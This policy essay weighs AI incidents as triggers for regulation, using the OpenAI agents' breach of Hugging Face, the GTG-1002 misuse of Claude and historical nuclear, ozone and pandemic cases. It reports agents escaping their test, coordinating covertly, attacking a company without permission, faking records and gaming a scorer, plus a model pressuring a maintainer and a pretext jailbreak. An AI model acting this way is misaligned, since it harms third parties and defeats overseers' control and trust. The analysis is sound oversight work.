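Under the first reading, the breach was a loss of control. The agents did things OpenAI had not authorised, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice that they had broken into another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. One of the three investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. But the aims Wijk and colleagues found in the agents' reasoning were mostly limited to passing the test and helping other agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

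Critics of the industry prefer to call such events security lapses, and OpenAI's record offers them plenty of evidence. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

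The remedies would also be familiar to any security team. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating whatever runs code and limiting what each credential can do, and says that what is new is the attacker's speed and autonomy. OpenAI adds that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it tested. But weak isolation doesn't explain why hundreds of the agents, once out, went on to attack another company after noting that they had no permission. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the findings, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

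Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, offers a third reading. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he describes "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". This is partly right, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack, removed the filters that might have stopped them and trained the main model to keep going. But the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program. Some agents also ruined their own chances of passing so that the group could learn how the scorer worked, which is hard to describe as following directions. Thierer was speaking in late July, about a month before the detailed reports came out, and was relying on "most accounts" at the time.

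The law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. Her worry about self-interest is reasonable, since OpenAI's first announcement used the flattering phrase "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" when describing an accident. However, the August findings do not depend on that announcement. Hugging Face had its own logs, and Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning themselves, though OpenAI supplied the transcripts.

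The first two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. OpenAI's test environment was badly isolated, and its model would attack a stranger's systems to pass a test. An official still has to choose which problem to act on. Better isolation would be the natural response to a security lapse, and the model could stay in use. The model's conduct, however, would be a reason to restrict the model itself.

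### GTG-1002 and a Canadian archive

An earlier case was less clear. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of hackers, which it called GTG-1002, had used its Claude model for espionage. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. They got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

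Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as this sounded. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other companies would need to check its account or look for the same intruders. Anthropic itself said that the hackers relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools, and that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The 80 to 90% figure also doesn't show whether Claude made the difference, because that depends on what the same hackers could have done without it, which nobody outside the group knows.

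In the Canadian case, even who was responsible is uncertain. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found signs of AI agents trying to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce called the attempts rudimentary and said they had apparently failed. The attempts resembled activity Transluce had recently traced to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to the company. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The government saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

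### Four kinds of doubt

The doubts about these cases fall into four kinds.

| Doubt | Hugging Face | GTG-1002 | Library and Archives Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Unknown at first; settled within about a week | Anthropic blames a Chinese state group; outsiders cannot check | Possibly OpenAI's agents |
| Did AI make the difference? | Yes, since no human directed the attack | Disputed | Unclear; the attempts were simple |
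| Was the behaviour intended? | Not by OpenAI, although it had asked for hacking | Yes, by the hackers | Unknown |
| How bad was it? | Deep access, little known harm | A few successful break-ins | No sign of a break-in |

The culprit is the easiest of the four to establish after the fact if the records survive, but even a short delay matters for a trigger. On 16 July Hugging Face had a confirmed intrusion and good evidence that an AI had carried it out. That would satisfy a rule such as "suspend the model after one confirmed intrusion", but nobody knew which model to suspend. OpenAI kept running the research model and did not stop all work with it until 25 July.

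Doubts about AI's contribution and about intent tend to arise in different kinds of incident. When people misuse a model, as GTG-1002 did, their intentions are fairly obvious, and the dispute is over how much the model helped. No human hacker shares the work when agents act without permission, so the dispute is instead over whether the developer's instructions invited the behaviour. Both disputes will therefore arise under a rule that covers misuse and loss of control, though seldom in the same case.

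Intent was clearer in another 2026 incident than it was at Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. According to the Associated Press timeline, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. This makes it much harder to argue that the model was only carrying out its assigned task.

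More facts do not necessarily settle how bad an incident was. The Hugging Face agents could have done enormous damage with the access they had, but they opened only five customer datasets. Whether people see a minor incident or a near-catastrophe depends on whether they judge it by the losses or by the access. Reactions also depend on who is responsible. Schneier thinks the same attack would have become an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. He also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law, and compares the breach with the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988.

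### Do people dismiss clumsy incidents?

One argument against waiting for incidents is that the early ones will not look frightening. A system that is only just capable of causing harm will usually fail, or succeed in a ridiculous way. Observers will conclude from this that the danger is overblown. If systems then improve quickly, the first competent attempt may come before anyone has revised that opinion.

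The cases only partly fit. The Canadian attempts were clumsy, and the AI spy was not very intimidating because it invented passwords. The purpose of the Hugging Face attack was absurd, since the agents already had what they needed to pass, but they carried it out with considerable skill. Thierer and Klonick still played it down. Thierer argued that the system had followed directions, and Klonick argued that people with something to gain had exaggerated the story. So people can dismiss an incident even when the AI was competent. The breach was hardly ignored, though, since a bill to require kill switches reached Congress two days after OpenAI's announcement.

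The argument is stronger for events inside OpenAI. On 8 May an agent that could not reach some files it needed tried to break through to the internet and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. The alert that did not seem serious enough to stop a test came a month later. As late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not realised that agents were coordinating. The break-in at Hugging Face came just over two months after the failed attempt on 8 May.

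This sequence looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. OpenAI trains and tests models on a vast scale, and most strange behaviour leads to nothing serious. Still, the specialists closest to the early signs dismissed them. If they treated agents' attempts to get out as a maintenance problem, a regulator reading short reports might easily do the same.

### Could anyone trace a pandemic to AI?

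A second argument is that the worst incident involving biological weapons might never be counted as an AI incident. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to solve laboratory problems that would otherwise have stopped him, then releases a virus. The outbreak comes to light weeks later, perhaps in another country. Investigators would have to show that the release was deliberate, find the person responsible, recover his conversations with the model, and establish that the advice had mattered. Because all four steps have to succeed, the overall chance of success falls quickly. For illustration, a 50% chance at each step gives about a 6% chance of completing all four, and an 80% chance at each step gives about 41%.

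The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed years after the pandemic began. Tracing a pandemic to AI would also require establishing that an AI had advised the virus's maker, and the virus's genome would not reveal that.

The hacking cases partly support the argument. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the culprit because each had detailed records, and the same stolen credentials appeared in both sets. Computers routinely keep such records, but there is no comparable record when a virus passes between strangers. Even with computer records, Transluce could not be sure who had tried to hack the Canadian archive.

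The claim that an AI-assisted pandemic might never be traced is weaker for models that run on a developer's own servers. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign by watching how people used its model. A developer that hosts a chatbot could similarly, in principle, notice suspicious questions about viruses, perhaps before anyone released one, and could search its records after an outbreak.

It is much stronger for models that people can download. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, commercial models refused to analyse the attack, so the company ran a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. It noted as an advantage that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. Someone planning a biological attack would have the same privacy. The developer would have no record of the conversations, so unless police found the computer, a rule that requires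 proof of AI's role before restricting anything would not apply.

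## Do written definitions of an incident catch real ones?

Investigators can agree on every fact of an incident and still find that no rule applies to it. The Hugging Face breach, for example, arguably fell outside American state law, and experts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it in Europe. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered it either, even though the Act's sponsors cited the breach.

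### Ten incidents and eight criteria

The most systematic test of such definitions comes from Gomez and colleagues. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from incident rules in health, finance and other fields, then walked ten documented cases through them. An assessor applies the criteria in order:

1. **AI causation.** Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military use, remove the case?
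3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough, even if nobody has shown harm.
4. **Pattern.** Does the case share a root cause with other recent cases? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. **Harm.** Does the harm belong to a recognised category (5a), and has it reached level 4, "severe", or level 5, "catastrophic" (5b)?
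6. **Spread.** Does containing the incident require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The result is a recommendation about the international response. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. A national regulator might still care about a discarded case.

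| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002 hackers use Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard |
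| Israeli forces reportedly use AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| Pro-Kremlin websites plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Five cases escalated, two produced alerts and three dropped out. Moltbook shows why the near-miss criterion is useful. Security researchers got into its database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was modest, but it could have been severe if criminals had got in first.

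The ricin plot was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation is sensible, but it would also exclude the untraceable AI-assisted pandemic described earlier.

### The Grok images, step by step

At the peak, thousands of Grok users, acting separately, were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, some of them of minors. The case passes the causation test because Grok produced the images, although nobody can show that a particular victim would have been spared without Grok. No exemption applies. The case does not qualify for immediate escalation because it involves no weapons, leaked weights or loss of control.

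An assessor who looked at one image at a time would still not escalate the case, because a single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity. The pattern criterion lets the assessor treat all the images as one case, because they came from the same feature. Gomez and colleagues put the combined harm at level 4 to 5, and because the harm also crosses borders, the case escalates.

The paper is inconsistent about this result, however. It also reports that neither the Grok case nor the psychological harm case reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the method has no way to add scores across categories. Under a strict reading of the rules, both cases would become alerts, and only three of the ten would escalate. The paper argues that the harm was clearly severe because regulators treated it as severe. Their response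 is reasonable evidence after the fact, but a trigger can't depend on it, because the trigger is meant to prompt that response.

The GTG-1002 result is also puzzling because the case qualified for immediate escalation even though espionage does not obviously meet any of the three conditions on that list.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. They were also testing their own framework and did not run the ten cases through the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 in the same way, so their criticisms of those laws rest mainly on reading the legal texts. Because all ten cases were already public, the test cannot show how many incidents never come to light.

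### Four ways to miss an incident

The paper identifies four design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm even when the danger arises earlier. Suppose an employee copies and sells a model's weights, and the company finds out the next day. Under California's law, the theft does not yet count as a critical safety incident, because nobody has died or been injured. Months later, someone uses the stolen model in an attack abroad. The theft now meets the definition if someone can connect the attack to that model, though neither the company nor the victims could see both events. By then, the best chance of recovering the weights has passed.

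Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one can see both the danger and the resulting damage. The theft of weights from a sufficiently dangerous model would meet all three conditions.

Some definitions also treat each incident separately. California defines a catastrophe as a "single incident" and has no rule for adding up related ones. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), by contrast, requires financial firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) found a similar problem in draft EU guidance on high-risk AI systems, which assumed that one system would fail on one occasion. The paper cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms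 reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. In such a case, an investigator might not find a single algorithm at fault.

Some thresholds are also impractical to test. The EU definition includes breaches of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". A developer applying it would have to list those obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would appear in its data. California's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage are much easier to check, but a hack that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. DORA uses more moderate figures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

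The last pattern is applying rules for single events to ongoing conditions, such as psychological harm from chatbots. A 15-day reporting deadline has no start date for such conditions. The paper's framework has the same weakness, because harm that is always present in many countries always meets the criterion for spread.

The paper's remedy, watching for abnormal changes in the harm, would need better data than companies publish now. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for "disempowerment", meaning the chatbot might undermine a user's judgement, in fewer than one in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But OpenAI tracks different harms, and both companies have published occasional studies instead of continuous data. A regulator could not yet build a common trigger from their figures.

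### Hugging Face under state law

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the Hugging Face breach with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that did not occur at Hugging Face, so the breach could qualify only as the fourth, deception of the developer.

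In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive, because public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that some agents had faked parts of the record, which made deception look more likely. The exclusion for tests that provoke deception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking. A materially higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest element to establish, because nobody was hurt and the known losses were small.

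The July uncertainty also shows that the law is circular. A government needs a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the developer has to send one only if the model did. Arnold and Llerena would still require a report for deception or loss of control, and would also require reports of other unexpected or revealing events.

### Hugging Face under the EU's AI Act

The disagreement is sharper in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules. He cites an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and notes that the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. The research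 model behind most of the attack was unreleased.

His argument has two problems. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were attacking a real company, even though OpenAI had not planned it. Second, about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers. If every agent had run on the unreleased model, the case for an exemption would have been much stronger. An almost identical breach could therefore escape the duty because of which model the developer was testing.

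The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty."

Even if the Act covers the model, the event must have led to one of the listed harms. The agents did not kill anyone or shut down critical infrastructure, so the most likely match is "serious harm to property". It is unclear whether stolen credentials and a large clean-up qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised them. The voluntary code of practice does cover serious security breaches, which supports treating the attack as reportable.

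OpenAI's conduct does little to clarify the threshold for reporting. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a formal report about another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Nothing was stolen and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Yet a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

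Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests why a company might report more than the law requires. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just acknowledged that it needed to disclose more. Under the code, companies should also consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, but the Act does not mention near misses. A developer may therefore have records of events that it has no clear duty to report.

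### Hugging Face under the AI Kill Switch Act

Tom's Hardware and Fox News judged that the breach probably would not have triggered the bill's emergency power. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. In its first statement, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI said the breach occurred "during an internal evaluation".

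The U.S. House of Representatives text is less clear than these accounts suggest. Without the exclusion, the breach would easily qualify as a loss-of-control scenario, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that the red-teaming ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, includes tests without a controlled environment. The Secretary's better argument is probably that the break-in happened on the servers of Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

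Broadband Breakfast raises a second doubt, that the bill may not cover the research model because it was unreleased and the bill applies to systems offered to third parties. The bill, however, defines a "covered technology" as any AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. Only a covered company has to serve third parties and earn $500 million. OpenAI might qualify through its commercial products, and an order could then reach an unreleased model that had cost enough to develop. But the company must offer and earn money from "such technology", and a stricter court could read that as the same system that caused the incident. The research model would then be exempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol would count only if it had earned $500 million in 2025.

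The breach may have helped the bill politically, but it is very unlikely to have shaped this wording. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight days before OpenAI accepted responsibility.

Incident definitions need some exclusion for testing. Otherwise, a developer that deliberately provoked bad behaviour in a laboratory would have to report it each time it succeeded, and might run fewer tests. Excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment would avoid that problem, and the definition would still cover the attack on Hugging Face.

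### Who sees the incident first?

Even a better definition would not trigger restrictions if the developer kept the incident quiet, and outsiders might conclude that nothing had happened. Gomez and colleagues observe that the early signs of most AI incidents are visible almost exclusively to developers, who have the least incentive to report them. Reporting can lead to bad publicity, an investigation and, under the Kill Switch Act, an order to shut down a product.

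There is some evidence of this. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the German wiki for weeks before they said anything publicly. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents involving the company's agents besides the Hugging Face breach (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). Even if the total is accurate, it does not show how many incidents OpenAI concealed. OpenAI did announce its part in the Hugging Face breach, but only after the victim had made the break-in public.

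The case for compulsory reporting is that governments know much less about AI systems than the companies that build them. Arnold and Llerena add that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, including those involving unreleased models. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

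A strict reporting deadline can distract staff who are still trying to contain an incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report later, with periodic reports for less urgent events. A more serious objection is that if companies must report only what their risk assessments find, they can avoid reporting bad results by not looking for them. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments, which seems essential if the reporting duty is to work.

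Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Kill Switch Act would exempt the nonpublic information they submit from freedom-of-information laws, and the Secretary would have to report an incident to Congress only after issuing an order. If a company reported an incident and the Secretary did nothing, the public might never hear about it. Confidentiality could make companies more willing to report, but it would remove one of the main advantages of an incident trigger, which is that ordinary people can see why the government is acting.

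Employees can expose a company that breaks the rules. The EU's AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting channel for staff and contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes it as a secure inbox where they can also answer follow-up questions. Fortune (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025. As of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, the committee had still not held a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

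Anonymity offers limited protection when only a few people know about an incident, because a detailed account may identify its author. An employee may also misread an ambiguous event or reveal information that would help an attacker. Neither whistleblowers nor a reporting duty can help while a company is unaware of an incident, as OpenAI was for more than a week after the breach.

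## When have accidents in other fields led to binding rules?

Governments may write no new rules after an accident, even when it is public and nobody disputes the facts. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima both reached the top level of the international severity scale, and governments responded to both through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but after Fukushima they endorsed an action plan that no country had to follow.

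### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that policy changes when three largely separate processes, or "streams", meet and open a "window of opportunity". In the problem stream, an issue suddenly gains attention, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, usually over years. The politics stream determines whether the people in power are willing and able to act, which can depend on an election or a shift in the public mood.

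Most windows for policy change close before anyone uses them, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*. Attention shifts before anyone can design a good law, so the solution usually has to exist before the disaster. Officials may not keep paying attention to a problem unless they know a solution is available. The people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs therefore spend years making a favourite proposal cheaper and more acceptable, then wait for a problem to attach it to.

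Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident combined a new safety concern with an existing policy and voter support. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but a later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Two weeks after the accident in Japan in March 2011, the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power for decades, won enough votes to lead the government of a large German state. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022.

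Identifying the three streams afterwards is much easier than predicting in the week of an accident whether they will meet. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 studies from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, but also report a common complaint that researchers define its concepts inconsistently. Kingdon was describing the US federal government, where power is unusually divided, but researchers have since applied his ideas to dozens of other countries.

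### Birkland's focusing events

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem. Under his definition, an event can qualify by revealing the possibility of greater harm later, so a near miss could count.

Birkland measured attention through news coverage and congressional testimony. For most kinds of disaster, attention to the underlying problem rose with the damage and the news coverage, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, but each field's internal politics also made a substantial difference. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their field, and that interest groups often tried to expand or contain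 the issue. Such differences between fields are plausible because, unlike an earthquake, a reactor accident involves an owner with a reason to call it a one-off.

These results concern attention, and it is far easier to hold a hearing than to pass a law. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), examines policy change. It proposes that learning after a disaster depends on experience accumulated from earlier ones, and the history of nuclear power supports this view.

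### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a cooling failure that operators' mistakes made worse. Very little radioactive material escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. The accident was a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk visible. The industry set up its own inspection body that December, and in August 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued binding rules on emergency planning. Other governments studied the accident and improved their operators' training. They could do that without a treaty, and no fallout had crossed a border to make them think they needed one.

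By early 1985, the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on helping other countries after a nuclear accident and on sharing information about radioactive releases that cross borders.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. Negotiators built on existing guidelines, and governments adopted two conventions on 26 September. One requires a country to warn others when an accident could affect them, and the other sets out how countries ask for and provide help.

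Neither convention requires reactors to be safer or restricts building them. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that governments can quickly agree to tell each other about accidents, but much weaker evidence that they would agree as quickly to restrict a technology.

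A tsunami on 11 March 2011 knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima, and three reactors melted down. IAEA members endorsed an action plan six months later, almost as fast as they had acted in 1986, but they accepted no legal duties. Most of the fallout had drifted over the Pacific, and the conventions on warning and assistance already existed. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 treaty to strengthen the duty to upgrade old reactors. In 2015 the treaty's members settled for a non-binding declaration.

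The Fukushima accident led to binding rules below the global level. Japan created a new regulator in 2012, and the European Union tightened its law on reactor safety in 2014.

### How a measurement became an event

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits for years. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

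Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

The ozone loss over Antarctica built up over years rather than in a sudden accident. A British team had measured ozone there since the 1950s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its processing software had flagged the very low values as possible errors. Once the British figures were published, the loss had a date, a place and a memorable name, and people could respond to it much as they would to a disaster.

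Accidents and measurements are less separate as triggers in politics than in law. A legal text can specify either one, and a court can tell which it requires. In politics, a measurement can also create an opportunity for new rules, as an accident can, if it changes sharply enough or someone announces it well enough. No government had promised in advance to cut CFCs if ozone fell below a set level, so the ozone reading was not a metric trigger in the strict sense.

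Few statistics get the reception that accidents do. In *Information Matters…Sometimes*, DeLeo (2017) describes governments as inundated with data on social problems. Interest groups also compete to have their preferred statistic adopted as the official measure of a problem, according to Policy & Politics' *Data Matters…Sometimes*. In an article from Bentley University, DeLeo still sees promise in measurements, because policy prompted by focusing events, such as accidents, is reactive.

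The cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain when countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, so the negotiators had largely set the hole aside. The research flights that gave the strongest evidence against CFCs were still under way. Other factors helped them reach agreement. The Vienna Convention gave the negotiators a forum, the US government supported strong controls, and the chemical company DuPont had said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

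### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

The respiratory disease SARS spread to nearly 30 countries and territories in 2003 and killed almost 800 people. Two years later, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a new version of the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding. Countries previously had to report only a few named diseases, but the new version requires them to report any event that might become an international health emergency. Members had asked for this revision in 1995, and SARS made it more urgent.

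Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, over ten times as many as SARS. The WHO reformed its emergency work after critics blamed it for declaring an emergency too late, but its members adopted no new binding agreement. The number of deaths doesn't determine the legal response. Nearly all of Ebola's victims lived in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, while SARS had reached Toronto, Hong Kong and Singapore.

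COVID-19 caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, by the WHO's estimate. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, without the United States. The agreement gives the WHO no direct power to enforce it. Members adopted it before finishing its annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the benefits of studying them, and no country could sign the agreement until the annex was finished.

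| Case | Harm | Already in place | Time to binding global rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths; 140,000 people left | National regulator; IAEA | None (US rules in 17 months) |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths; fallout across Europe | IAEA and its voluntary guidelines | 5 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Few if any radiation deaths; over 100,000 evacuated | IAEA and the post-Chernobyl treaties | None |
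| Ozone hole, 1985 | Future risk of skin cancer and other damage | Vienna Convention; substitutes in prospect | 28 months (13 years from the hypothesis) |
| SARS, 2003 | Almost 800 deaths | WHO; a revision under way since 1995 | 26 months |
| Ebola, 2014–16 | Over 11,000 deaths | WHO and the 2005 regulations | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | About 15 million excess deaths in two years | WHO and the 2005 regulations | Over 4 years |

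### Do five conditions explain the difference?

One explanation is that an event leads to an international agreement when five conditions hold: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and someone has a solution ready. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Binding global rule |
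|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | No |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Partly | No |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
| Ebola | Yes | Yes | Mostly regional | Weak | Partly | No |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Weak | Partly | Yes |

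An institution was present in every case, so that alone can't explain why the outcomes differed, though it might still be essential. Without the IAEA, somebody would have had to persuade Cold War enemies to meet in 1986, and setting up a new forum could easily have taken years. But none of these cases shows what happens without such an institution, which would be the more useful test for AI.

A clear cause has been neither necessary nor sufficient for binding international rules. It was clear what had happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but no binding global rule followed. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. They also agreed on pandemic rules while still arguing about where COVID-19 came from, although that argument probably made the talks harder.

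The explanation that best fits these seven cases is harm across borders, which was widespread in the four that led to binding global rules and limited in the other three. Among those four, having a draft ready seems to explain much of the difference in how quickly countries agreed on rules. Negotiators could start from written guidelines after Chernobyl and from an unfinished revision after SARS. After COVID-19, countries had to start the Pandemic Agreement nearly from scratch.

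Political alignment is difficult to test because the best evidence for it is usually whether governments reached an agreement. It could help predict agreements only if someone could measure it before talks began. With five conditions and only seven cases, at least one condition was also likely to fit the outcomes well by chance.

### The accidents missing from the list

These seven cases are also famous, and an accident that changes the law is more likely to become famous. Suppose 20 of 100 serious accidents lead to new rules, and historians remember 16 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80. Two-thirds of the 24 accidents they remember will have led to rules, compared with one-fifth of all 100.

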